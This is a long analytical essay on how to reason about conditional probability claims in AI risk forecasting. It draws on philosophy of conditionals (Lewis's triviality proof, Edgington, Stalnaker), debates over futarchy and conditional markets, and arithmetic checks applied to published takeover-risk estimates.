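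Nearly everyone finds 1/10 the natural answer, and Edgington uses the example to argue that conditionals should not be based on similarity between worlds. The example matters for trend claims because the forecaster's X, like "over 10 cm", sets only a minimum. X is the claim that the length of tasks AI can do doubles *at least* once every seven months. In a future where growth falters, the smallest change that would make X true is growth just fast enough to meet that minimum.

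Oversight aside, her 300 growth futures might include 100 in which growth only just meets the condition, with a risk of 0.20, and 200 in which it is much faster, with a risk of 0.50. Her conditional probability would still be (20 + 100)/300, or 0.40. Imaging would move all 700 of the other futures into the slow group, giving (160 + 100)/1,000, or 0.26. Anyone who supposes that growth continues by picturing "the same world, with slightly more progress" is doing something like this, and will understate the risk if faster growth is more dangerous.

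Imaging can give the same answer as do(X), depending on which futures count as closest. In the oversight example, suppose the closest growth future is one with the same level of oversight. The 250 futures with weak oversight and no growth then move to weak oversight with growth, and the 450 with strong oversight and no growth move to strong oversight with growth. The risk is now 0.46 for the 500 futures with weak oversight and 0.10 for the 500 with strong oversight, so the overall risk is 0.28, which matches do(X). Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities in acyclic causal models, where no variable causes itself through any chain of effects. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, uses imaging to interpret actions described with an "or", which the standard causal approach had left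 out. "Make growth continue at this rate or some faster one" is such an action.

Most criticism of imaging concerns closeness, which the rule leaves undefined. Pearl prefers to start from the mechanisms that produce events and derive similarities afterwards, if at all. That seems better for AI risk, because people can look for evidence on whether loose supervision speeds up development, while it is hard to know what evidence would show that one imaginary 2032 is closer to ours than another.

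### "If a treaty is signed" and "if labs pause"

In many conditional forecasts about AI, the "if" clause describes someone's decision, and the reasons for that decision often bear on the risk. For example, governments might sign a treaty restricting AI because a serious incident had frightened them, and that incident would also be evidence that AI was more dangerous than people had thought.

Some separate invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Say there is a 20% chance of a serious incident. Governments sign a treaty in 80% of the futures with an incident and in 10% of those without one. The treaty always helps: it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30% after an incident, and from 10% to 5% otherwise. Out of 1,000 futures:

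| | Treaty signed | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 160 futures, 48 catastrophes | 40 futures, 20 catastrophes |
| No incident | 80 futures, 4 catastrophes | 720 futures, 72 catastrophes |
| Total | 240 futures, 52 catastrophes | 760 futures, 92 catastrophes |

The risk if governments sign a treaty is 52/240, about 22%, and the risk if they don't is 92/760, about 12%. Both forecasts are accurate, but they don't measure the treaty's effect. Forcing a treaty on every future would give a risk of 10%, and preventing one in every future would give 18%, so a newspaper would be wrong to report from these forecasts that a treaty nearly doubles the danger. Such forecasts can also make a treaty look more effective than it is, if governments sign treaties mainly when they already trust each other and supervise their companies well.

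An AI company knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't. If it pauses because an internal test went badly, the pause is alarming news about the technology, but it may still be the safest thing to do. A forecaster can therefore raise her estimate of the risk after the announcement without implying that the pause was a mistake.

### Conditional prediction markets

A market in conditional bets has the same problem. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, if a stated condition is not met, traders get their money back. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy.

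Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) argues that these prices reveal correlations, not effects. Dynomight imagines two markets on the risk of nuclear war, one for the case where Donald Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine and one for the case where he doesn't. Traders in the first market would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also consider that such an order suggests Trump is in a mood to do other risky things, which would push the price up too. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already made this point with an election, where a common cause affects both who wins and whether the country suffers a nuclear attack.

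Dynomight argues that promising to let the market's price decide, to keep out hidden motives, would not help, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and traders in the other coin get refunds. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

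*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey then set up this experiment on the prediction site Manifold. Bailey promised in the rules to reveal the nature of coin B a day before trading closed. Traders bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were sound by the time the market closed.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both this case and a variant with an unpredictable closing time produce badly biased prices. He replies that the bias arises only if traders set prices, new information then comes out, and somebody then uses it to decide. Organisers can avoid that order by announcing the decision time just beforehand and letting insiders trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can run a market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*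 adds that a futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since a random decision reveals nothing about anybody's reasons.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* takes randomness further by having the organiser decide at random 0.1% of the time and cancel every bet the other 99.9%. Traders then make or lose money only when the decision was random, so their prices should estimate the decision's effect. Commenters objected that hardly anyone will research a bet carefully when it has a 99.9% chance of being cancelled. The reply was to offer a subsidy 1,000 times larger and insure against having to pay it.

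*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is the most thorough reply to Hanson, and it denies that putting the market in charge removes the bias. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe that the market would approve such a waste only in a strong economy, they will treat approval as evidence of a strong economy. The price conditional on approval then rises, even though everyone knows the statue does harm. A bailout has the opposite problem, because traders would take its approval as confirmation that a crisis is coming.

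The essay also argues that a rich company can push a market price to the level it wants when bets rarely count. If 1% of markets settle and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time, a contractor could risk nearly 160 times the value of a contract on raising its own price and still expect to profit. This is a serious practical worry. The essay's further claim, that prices would become merely conditional again as soon as officials acted on them, is less convincing, because the bets pay out only when a coin toss made the decision.

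None of these remedies suits an AI treaty well. Governments won't sign or reject one by lottery, they negotiate for years without a single announced moment of decision, and the people who know most about the reasons for the decision are often forbidden to trade on what they know. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to use with care.

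Forecasting question writers can remove some of the bias by putting the suspected common cause into the condition. In the treaty example, they would ask for the risk with and without a treaty, first if there has been a serious incident and then if there has not. The answers would be 30% with a treaty and 50% without one after an incident, and 5% and 10% if there was no incident, so the treaty lowers the risk in both cases. Weighting these answers by the 20% chance of an incident gives the earlier figures of 10% and 18%. This method corrects only for causes the question writer thought of, which may not include a government's private reasons for signing.

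## Whether confidence in a conditional is belief in a further fact

The forecaster's 0.30 is her confidence that the task-length trend will continue, which is a matter of fact. Her 0.40 for "if growth continues, catastrophe follows" may also be confidence in a fact, a further one beyond whether growth continues and whether catastrophe happens, that makes the "if" sentence true or false. If so, she could treat the sentence like any other factual claim. She could learn it from an expert, average its probability over several scenarios, deny it, or put it inside a longer "if" sentence, and the ordinary rules of probability would apply each time.

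Since the 1970s, philosophers have published a series of proofs against this view. The proofs affect some natural ways of reasoning with the 0.40, but not the number itself, which is just 0.12 divided by 0.30.

### Ramsey, Adams and Stalnaker

In 1929 Frank Ramsey described how people assess an "if" sentence. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are unsure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. Ramsey added that if p proves false, the two people's degrees of belief in q given p become void.

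The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory on this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. Adams's thesis is that the probability of "if X, Y" is P(Y|X) when neither X nor Y contains another "if". Robert Stalnaker's stronger thesis is that "if X, Y" states a proposition, something true or false in each possible future, and that the probability of this proposition is P(Y|X). His thesis also covers sentences with one "if" inside another, whereas *A misleading triviality argument* notes that Adams's does not. Stalnaker proposed that "if X, Y" is true when Y holds in the possible world that makes X true and otherwise differs least from the actual one.

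Both theses give the answers that most people find obvious. Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, imagines a card drawn at random and placed face down. How confident should you be that it's an ace if it's red, that it's a spade if it's black, and that it's a diamond if it's an eight? The answers are 1/13, 1/2 and 1/4, and Bacon asks anyone who rejects them to give the right ones. Stalnaker's thesis is also attractive because it treats conditionals as ordinary propositions, so the usual accounts of "and", "or", "not" and valid argument apply to them unchanged.

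### Lewis's proof

In 1976 David Lewis proved that no proposition can do what Stalnaker's thesis requires. Write X→Y for the proposition that "if X, Y" supposedly states. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. X→Y is the same proposition whatever the person considering it believes.
2. Its probability obeys the standard rules, including the law of total probability.
3. When a reasonable person learns a fact, her new probabilities are her old probabilities given that fact.
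4. Stalnaker's thesis holds for every reasonable person, both before and after she learns something.

Charlow (2015), in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, reviews the proof, which takes five steps for the forecaster.

*Step 1.* By assumption 2, she can split the probability of X→Y according to whether a catastrophe happens:

P(X→Y) = P(X→Y|Y) × P(Y) + P(X→Y|not Y) × P(not Y).

*Step 2.* Suppose she learned that a catastrophe will happen. By assumptions 1 and 3, her new probability for X→Y would be P(X→Y|Y).

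*Step 3.* By assumption 4, this must equal her new probability of catastrophe given growth, which is 1 because she is already certain of catastrophe. So P(X→Y|Y) = 1.

*Step 4.* If she learned instead that there will be no catastrophe, the same reasoning would give P(X→Y|not Y) = 0.

*Step 5.* Putting these values into the first line gives

P(X→Y) = 1 × P(Y) + 0 × P(not Y) = P(Y).

The forecaster's P(Y) is 0.155, but under Stalnaker's thesis P(X→Y) is 0.40. If both were right, P(Y|X) would have to equal P(Y), and supposing that growth continues could never change anyone's estimate of the risk. That is absurd, so at least one assumption is false. The forecaster's table has four incompatible possibilities, and the conflict disappears only for someone who can't give positive probability to more than two. This restriction is why Lewis called it a triviality result.

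For X→Y to have a probability of 0.40, it must be true in 400 of the 1,000 futures. It is true in the 120 futures with growth and catastrophe and false in the 180 with growth and no catastrophe, so it must also be true in 280 of the 700 futures where growth falters. At most 35 of those 280 contain a catastrophe. X→Y is therefore true in at least 245 futures with neither growth nor catastrophe.

Now suppose she learns that there will be no catastrophe. This rules out 155 futures, but the 245 remain, so X→Y still has a probability of at least 245/845, or 29%. But if she is certain that there will be no catastrophe and unsure whether growth will continue, she should completely reject "if growth continues, catastrophe follows". She may still think that continued growth *would* have led to catastrophe, but that is a different claim.

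Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered two objections. One was that steps 3 and 4 assume a person might learn either a proposition or its negation. If the proposition is specific enough to be one person's total evidence, its negation is far too vague to be anyone else's. Lewis accepted this and derived the same contradiction from a finite list of specific, mutually exclusive pieces of evidence.

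The other objection was that people should never become certain of their evidence, since they might have misread it. Lewis then used a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which evidence makes Y more probable without making it certain, and the probabilities given Y and given not Y stay fixed. Under this rule, the probability of any ordinary proposition changes linearly with P(Y), but a conditional probability usually follows a curve. If such evidence raised the forecaster's P(Y) to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, her P(Y|X) would be about 0.48, 0.71 and 0.85. With a linear change, the middle value would be 0.66.

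Some philosophers still think that proofs like Lewis's give no good reason to reject Adams's thesis. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that these proofs rest on an implausibly strong standard for when reason requires us to follow a rule about credences, and that Lewis later abandoned this standard in other contexts.

### Proofs that need less

Alan Hájek found an argument in 1989 that doesn't involve learning anything. Suppose there are just three possible worlds, a, b and c, each with probability 1/3. Each proposition is true in none, one, two or all three of these worlds, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Let X be true in a and b, and let Y be true only in a. Then P(Y|X) is 1/2, and no proposition has that probability.

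Splitting c into two halves, with X→Y true in one and false in the other, gives X→Y the required probability of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, but it also creates new conditional probabilities. If c₁ is one of the halves, the probability of a, given that the actual world is a, b or c₁, is 2/5. No proposition has that probability, because every proposition's probability is now a multiple of 1/6. Hájek proved that when a probability function has finitely many values, some conditional probability is always left unmatched, because there are more conditional probability values than unconditional ones. In *The Fall of Adams' Thesis* he also uses this result against Adams's thesis.

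With infinitely many divisions, there can be enough propositions. In 1976 Bas van Fraassen constructed a conditional that satisfies Stalnaker's thesis for one person's probabilities at one time, even when conditionals contain other conditionals. Any probability space can be enlarged to include a conditional that fits the thesis. Triviality results therefore can't rule out every match within a single state of belief.

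Stalnaker proved that the nearest-world conditional can't satisfy the thesis for all propositions, even in one state of belief, so such a match requires giving up some of that conditional's logic. Hájek calls the match "easily torn asunder" by new information, as happened when the forecaster learned that there would be no catastrophe.

Richard Bradley showed in 2000 that the trouble doesn't depend on Stalnaker's thesis. He started from a much weaker principle, preservation: if you think X is possible and are certain that Y is false, you should be certain that "if X, Y" is false. Someone could narrow the possibilities to two futures, one of the 245 above with no growth, no catastrophe and a true X→Y, and one of the 180 with growth and no catastrophe, without knowing which is the actual one. This person thinks growth is possible and is certain there will be no catastrophe, but gives X→Y a positive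 probability, which violates preservation. The only way to prevent this is to say that X→Y is never true without Y, but then "if growth continues, catastrophe follows" could be true only if catastrophe happened.

Charlow uses this kind of result against Angelika Kratzer's theory, popular in linguistics, that an "if" clause only restricts another word in the sentence, such as "probably" or "must". Many linguists assume this theory escapes triviality. Charlow replies that it still assigns a proposition to a plain "if X, Y", so one can ask how probable that proposition is.

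### Ways out and what they cost

Adams and Dorothy Edgington don't treat X→Y as a proposition. On their view, making a conditional judgement means supposing one proposition and judging another under that supposition. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to sort the 700 futures where growth falters into those where her claim is true and those where it is false. The main drawback is that the standard account of "and", "or" and "not" applies only to propositions, so sentences that combine conditionals need a new theory. Lewis also asked why anyone should call the numbers assigned to conditionals "probabilities" if they don't obey the laws of probability.

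Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, defend a revised version of Adams's view with an example about a fair die. A roll is low if it is 1, 2 or 3, so the probability of "if the roll was low, it was a two" is 1/3. If you then learn that the roll was even, you should be certain of the conditional, because two is the only low even number. But learning something with a probability of 1/2 can at most double the probability of a proposition, so if the conditional were a proposition, its probability could rise no higher than 2/3. Ciardelli and Ommundsen conclude that the laws of probability hold for propositions, and that conditionals don't express propositions.

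In their version, supposing X means considering only the possibilities where X holds, and the "if" clause is a device for doing this. They can therefore say how likely a conditional is given some further fact, which Adams's original theory doesn't allow. They answer Lewis's complaint by noting that people called claims likely or unlikely long before there was a mathematical theory of probability. They add that questions can be joined by "and", as in "Where are you going, and when will you come back?", although questions don't state facts either. They acknowledge that their account doesn't yet include a full theory of compound sentences.

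Another response is to reject the first assumption and say that "if" expresses different propositions for people with different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Timothy Williamson that makes this response tempting. When a detector at a nuclear plant is working, warning lights show red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't. When the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and says "if the detector is working, the core is overheating". Another sees a green light and says "if the detector is working, the core is not overheating". Neither has made a mistake. A controller who trusts both engineers can't accept both conditionals when she supposes that the detector is working, but she can work out that it is broken.

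Lewis said that his proofs don't apply to theories in which the meaning of "if" varies in this way. Bacon develops one, and illustrates it with a car that runs out of fuel somewhere between 0 and 100 miles along a straight road, with every mile equally likely. Bob knows nothing else, and gives a probability of 1/50 to "if the car went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 60". Alice has checked the last 30 miles of road and found no car, so she gives the same sentence 1/20. Suppose they were judging the same proposition. Bob thinks it 70% likely that the car went no more than 70 miles, and on that assumption he should agree with Alice. His probability would then have to be at least 0.7 × 1/20, or 3.5%, but it is 2%. Bacon concludes that they are judging different propositions. Each person's probability matches the conditional probability when their own evidence fixes what "if" means.

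Bacon shows that a theory of this kind is consistent, though it gives up a rule of Stalnaker's logic that lets you swap antecedents when each holds if the other does. The theory also has trouble with conversations. Suppose you overhear Alice guess that if the die roll was low, it was a two. The probability that she is right is one in three, but if you then learn that the roll was even, she is certainly right. Ciardelli and Ommundsen object that both probabilities seem to be about the same thing Alice said, and its meaning can't change because of something you learned later.

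There is also a limit on what any theory with a shifting "if" can achieve. It can't always match conditional probabilities if three plausible assumptions hold:

- Whether a conditional is true depends only on the actual world and on which X-worlds the relevant evidence leaves open.
- Someone can learn "if X, Y" without learning that X and Y are both true.
- People who revise their beliefs don't reduce probabilities to zero unnecessarily.

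Three-valued theories keep a fixed meaning for "if" and add a third possibility besides true and false. Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that "if X, Y" is true when X and Y both hold, false when X holds without Y, and void when X fails, like a bet that is called off. The probability of a sentence is then the probability that it is true, given that it isn't void. For the forecaster this is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40. Schwarz explains in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that this approach avoids triviality because these "probabilities" break the standard rules that the triviality proofs rely on.

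De Finetti's account has trouble with conditionals joined by "and". In "if growth continues there will be a catastrophe, and if it doesn't there won't", one half is always void. Under de Finetti's rule for "and", both halves must be true, so the whole sentence can never be true and its probability is 0. Paul Égré, Lorenzo Rossi and Jan Sprenger tentatively favour a different rule that ignores a void half. The sentence is then true in 120 + 665 futures, which gives it a more sensible probability of 0.785. Schwarz objects that under this rule, adding something trivially true to a conditional changes its probability. The forecaster would give "if growth continues, catastrophe follows" a probability of 0.40, but "two is even, and if growth continues, catastrophe follows" would get 0.82, the probability of the material conditional.

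The choice of table also affects which arguments are valid. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger compared de Finetti's table with a later one, due to William Cooper and John Cantwell, that treats a void antecedent as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti's table doesn't support modus ponens, the step from "X" and "if X, Y" to "Y". The later table supports modus ponens, but not the step from "not Y" and "if X, Y" to "not X".

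Lewis considered something similar before proving that Stalnaker's thesis fails. In notes for an abandoned 1969 textbook, published in 2023, Lewis gave "if X, Y" the truth conditions of the material conditional but added a presupposition that X is true. Daniel Nolan argued in a 2026 review that this account fails for the usual reasons. Schwarz disagrees and thinks it might even handle "and" better than three-valued theories do. However, Lewis never said how presuppositions would combine.

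Several recent theories still treat conditionals as true or false but change how people revise their confidence in them. In 2012 Bradley proposed evaluating a conditional at *pairs* of worlds, the actual one and the one that would be actual if X were true. The forecaster could then count the claim as true in 280 of the 700 futures where growth falters, but she would have to redo the count each time she learned something. If she learned there would be no catastrophe, the 280 would drop to zero. Simon Goldstein, Paolo Santorio and Justin Khoo have since developed related theories. In all of these theories, conditionals have more complicated contents than ordinary propositions.

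Williamson, by contrast, thinks that there is an ordinary fact, and that it is the material conditional. People assess "if" sentences by supposing the antecedent, which Williamson regards as a useful rule of thumb that sometimes misleads them. Edgington replies that it would have to mislead them very badly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a road will be impassable if it snows. As the chance of snow falls from 50% to 25%, the probability of the material conditional rises from 60% to 80%, although nothing has changed about what snow would do to the road. This reply seems strong, and anyone who accepts it can't say that the forecaster is 40% confident in the material conditional.

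### Learning and averaging risk claims

Few people who write about AI risk need to choose among these theories. But they need to avoid inferences that work for ordinary facts and can fail for conditionals. Averaging over scenarios is one of the easiest of these to get wrong.

In the oversight example, the probability of catastrophe given growth is 0.40, because the risks under weak and strong oversight, 0.46 and 0.10, have to be weighted by the probability of each scenario *given growth*. An analyst who treated "if growth continues, catastrophe follows" as a fact would weight the two risks equally, because weak and strong oversight were equally likely overall, and would get 0.28.

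The 0.28 is also the interventional probability, so it is the correct answer to a different question. Ciardelli and Ommundsen allow that conditionals with "will" may have a second, interventional reading, but they show that the mistake is just as tempting where no such reading is available. For example, you picked one of two boxes at random and drew a ticket from the 100 inside. The first box had 90 red tickets, 81 of them with a dot, and the second had 10 red tickets, one with a dot. How likely is it that if your ticket was red, it had a dot? Averaging the proportions of red tickets with dots in the two boxes, 90% and 10%, gives 50%, but 82 of the 100 red tickets had dots, so the answer is 82%.

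Trusting an expert can lead to a similar error. Ciardelli and Ommundsen discuss a case from the philosopher Vann McGee in which a man has drowned and a stranger, probably Sherlock Holmes but possibly a fraud, calls it murder. The stranger is nearly sure that Brown did it, and certain that if Brown didn't, someone else did. It would be a mistake to reason that since the stranger is probably Holmes, and Holmes is always right, it is probable that if Brown didn't do it, someone else did. Brown's innocence would make it more likely that the stranger is a fraud and the death was an accident.

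Here is a version with invented numbers. You are 90% confident that an AI expert is reliable. The expert says that growth almost certainly won't continue, but that if it does, catastrophe is certain. Out of 1,000 futures:

| | Futures | Growth continues | Growth and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert is reliable | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert is unreliable | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 12 |

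Your probability of catastrophe given growth should be 12/50, or 24%, even though you are 90% confident in an expert who is certain of the conditional, because continued growth would be evidence that the expert was unreliable. So before adopting an expert's conditional estimate, it helps to ask whether you would still trust the expert if the condition came true.

### Denying and nesting them

People often deny a conditional without saying which of three things they mean. A critic who says "it's not true that if growth continues, catastrophe follows" might mean that if growth continues, there will be no catastrophe, which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.60. The critic might mean only that catastrophe isn't certain, which the forecaster already accepts. Under the material reading, the critic would be predicting that growth will continue *and* no catastrophe will follow, which the forecaster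 gives 0.18. Hardly anyone means this, since people can reject a warning about superintelligence without expecting anyone to build it. Asking for the critic's own P(Y|X) usually settles what they meant.

Risk arguments also put one "if" inside another, as in "if somebody builds AGI, then if it is misaligned, it takes over". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The natural reading of the nested claim is "if somebody builds AGI and it is misaligned, it takes over". Philosophers use the name import-export for the rule that the two forms are equivalent. Under this rule, the probability of the nested claim is the probability of takeover given AGI and misalignment.

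Import-export is a problem for the view that conditionals state ordinary facts. Allan Gibbard proved in 1981 that if they do, import-export makes every one of them equivalent to the material conditional. Take the sentence "if either growth falters or catastrophe happens, then if growth continues, catastrophe happens". By import-export, it is equivalent to "if either growth falters or catastrophe happens, and growth continues, then catastrophe happens". The second sentence is true by logic alone, so the first must be too. Then the fact that growth falters or catastrophe happens would be enough to make "if growth continues, catastrophe happens" true, and the forecaster's probability for that conditional would have to be at least 0.82.

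McGee used nested conditionals in 1985 to challenge modus ponens itself. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. Consider this argument:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.
- So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

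The first premise was certain, because there were only two Republicans in the race, and the second was very likely. The conclusion was almost certainly wrong, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would have won. Defenders of the material conditional accept the conclusion, since on their reading it means only that Reagan or Anderson will win. The first premise is false under Stalnaker's theory, because in the nearest world where a Republican wins, the winner is Reagan, and if Reagan hadn't won there, Carter would have. Edgington accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, but denies that this is a case of modus ponens, because "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" isn't a proposition. Her answer best fits what people think about the example.

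The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose companies refuse to build AGI while their systems keep failing alignment tests. Some more invented numbers describe the most capable AI system in 2040:

| | AGI | Not AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 20 futures, 19 takeovers | 80 futures, no takeovers |
| Aligned | 880 futures, no takeovers | 20 futures, no takeovers |

If we are 95% confident that if the leading system is AGI, then it takes over if it is misaligned, and 90% confident that the leading system will be AGI, someone might conclude that if the leading system is misaligned, it probably takes over. But if only 19 of the 100 possible futures with a misaligned leading system include a takeover, the probability of takeover given misalignment is 19%. If this were a valid argument about ordinary facts, doubts of 5% and 10% about its premises would allow at most 15% doubt about its conclusion.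 The doubt here is 81%, because misalignment is a sign that the system isn't AGI.

The conclusion would be as likely as the nested premise if AGI were certain, and nearly as likely if misalignment were no evidence about whether the system is AGI. Nobody can tell from the wording whether either is true. The safest way to write a nested claim is to state all its conditions together, as in "given that the system is AGI and is misaligned, the probability that it takes over is 95%", and to keep both conditions until each is known to hold.

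## Checking the conditional estimate against the unconditional one

An author who has stated every condition of a claim can check it against her other estimates, and so can her readers. Suppose the forecaster had published only P(X) = 0.30 and P(Y|X) = 0.40, and had never said how dangerous things would be if growth faltered. Her readers could still work out something about her overall risk. The futures with continued growth contribute 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.12. The others contribute 0.70 multiplied by an unknown probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so they add somewhere between 0 and 0.70. In general:

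P(X) × P(Y|X) ≤ P(Y) ≤ P(X) × P(Y|X) + 1 − P(X).

Her overall risk must therefore be between 0.12 and 0.82. Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, call this inference "probabilistic modus ponens", since it is what remains of modus ponens when both premises are uncertain. (The introduction to their paper misprints the upper limit, with 1 − P(Y|X) where it should have 1 − P(X).)

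The 0.82 is also the probability of the material conditional, "either growth falters or catastrophe happens". Jahn and Scheutz explain why the two numbers match in *Investigating a Generalization of Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*. The "or" statement is true whenever catastrophe happens, so catastrophe can't be more probable than the statement. Someone who is 82% confident in the statement can therefore put the overall risk at no more than 82%, but it could be far lower.

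The distance between the limits is 1 − P(X), which doesn't depend on the conditional risk. For the forecaster it is 70 points, so the upper limit rules out very little. If she were 95% sure that growth would continue, the distance would be five points. Adding premises doesn't usually narrow the range. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, credit Gilio with showing that the range gets wider as arguments of this kind gain premises.

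The gap closes if Y can't happen without X. The unknown probability is then zero, and the overall risk is exactly 0.12. Growiec and Prettner's model makes this assumption, so dividing the total risk in each of their nine scenarios by the probability that transformative AI arrives gives the conditional risk, which ranges from about 0.02% to 100%. The assumption that Y requires X needs defending each time, though. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, calculate the risk of permanent ruin following a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but add a separate term for ruin without one, because people could lose control of their future gradually. Leaving that term out would mean assuming it is zero.

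### Asking for the missing probability

The lower limit is the more useful one for checking other people's claims. Dividing it by P(Y|X) gives a ceiling on how likely the condition can be:

P(X) ≤ P(Y) / P(Y|X).

Someone who says there is a 40% chance of catastrophe if the trend continues, and a 1% chance overall, has to be at least 97.5% confident that the trend will stop. On her estimates, 10 out of 1,000 futures end in catastrophe. If 40% of the futures in which the trend continues end that way, the trend can continue in at most 25 of the 1,000. Her P(X), the probability that the trend continues, is therefore at most 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%.

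She may well believe that, but she should say so. The simplest way to find out is to ask her how likely the trend is to continue, preferably before showing her the division, so that she doesn't adjust her answer to fit. If she says 30%, her three numbers are inconsistent and at least one has to change. She could raise her overall risk to 12% or more, lower her conditional risk to about 3%, or decide that the trend is much less likely to continue than she thought.

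The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these she should choose. *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses the general problem that one person may accept an argument's premises and therefore its conclusion, while another finds the conclusion incredible and therefore rejects a premise. A critic who shows that the three numbers are inconsistent hasn't yet shown that the conditional risk is the wrong one.

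The 2.5% is a generous ceiling, because it assumes that every catastrophe happens in a future where growth continues. If she also gives the risk without continued growth, and it differs from the risk with it, her P(X) follows exactly:

P(X) = [P(Y) − P(Y|not X)] / [P(Y|X) − P(Y|not X)].

For the invented forecaster, this is (0.155 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), which equals her 0.30. For the person who says 40% and 1%, a risk of 0.5% without continued growth would lower P(X) to about 1.3%.

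Rounding matters more than usual here because the overall figure is often tiny. If "1%" could mean 0.5% to 1.5%, and "40%" could mean 35% to 45%, the ceiling on P(X) could be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.3%. Growiec and Prettner cite an overall risk estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. At that figure, a 40% conditional risk would require P(X) to be below 1%.

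Pessimists can also check their numbers, using the upper limit on P(X). Suppose someone puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 80%, but says it would be only 10% if governments signed a strong treaty. Then humanity avoids catastrophe in 200 of 1,000 possible futures. Since it avoids catastrophe in 90% of the futures with a treaty, at most 222 futures can have one. To be consistent, the person must therefore give the treaty no more than about a 22% chance. In general, P(X) can't exceed (1 − P(Y))/(1 − P(Y|X)).

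### Two recent sets of estimates

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around a 20% chance that such an explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the interview itself, Erdil said "10-20%" over three years, for an explosion driven by better software on a fixed amount of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%.

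The table pairs each of these probabilities with three conditional risks, which are invented to cover a wide range and don't come from either source. Each cell gives the lowest overall risk consistent with its row and column.

| Risk if the explosion happens | Explosion 10% likely | Explosion 20% likely | Explosion 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% | 45% |

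Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion and thinks an explosion would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe must put the overall risk at 8% or more, so they can't also hold that it is 1%. To keep the 1%, they would have to put the risk from an explosion at 5% or less. The 8% is a minimum because catastrophe could also come later or by another route. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so any risk Erdil sees might lie mostly after 2029.

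Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the minimum by 2.5, while going from the lowest conditional risk to the highest multiplies it by nine. People who argue about timing may therefore disagree more about what happens afterwards. Patel reports that another important crux between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how well future AIs would treat people.

The interview also shows how easily people drop the condition from a conditional claim. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo rejected this description and said that *unless* we substantially slow down the AI companies, misaligned AIs will probably be in control in a couple of years. Applying the division to these two statements would not show how likely Kokotajlo thinks a slowdown is, because the formula works only if Y is the same event, with the same deadline, in both. Here one statement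 is about everyone dying and the other is about losing control.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, provides a second set. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano gave three estimates for the next year:

- an AI takeover is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"
- if developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them, the risk is significantly more than 10%
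- if developers don't slow down, there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence.

Constantin (2026) puts the first of these estimates in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and states the conditions on the other two in the article. The second and third both assume that nobody slows down, so one can be divided by the other. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence and no slowdown is more than 0.10 divided by a third, or 30%. If "significantly more" means 20%, that risk is 60%.

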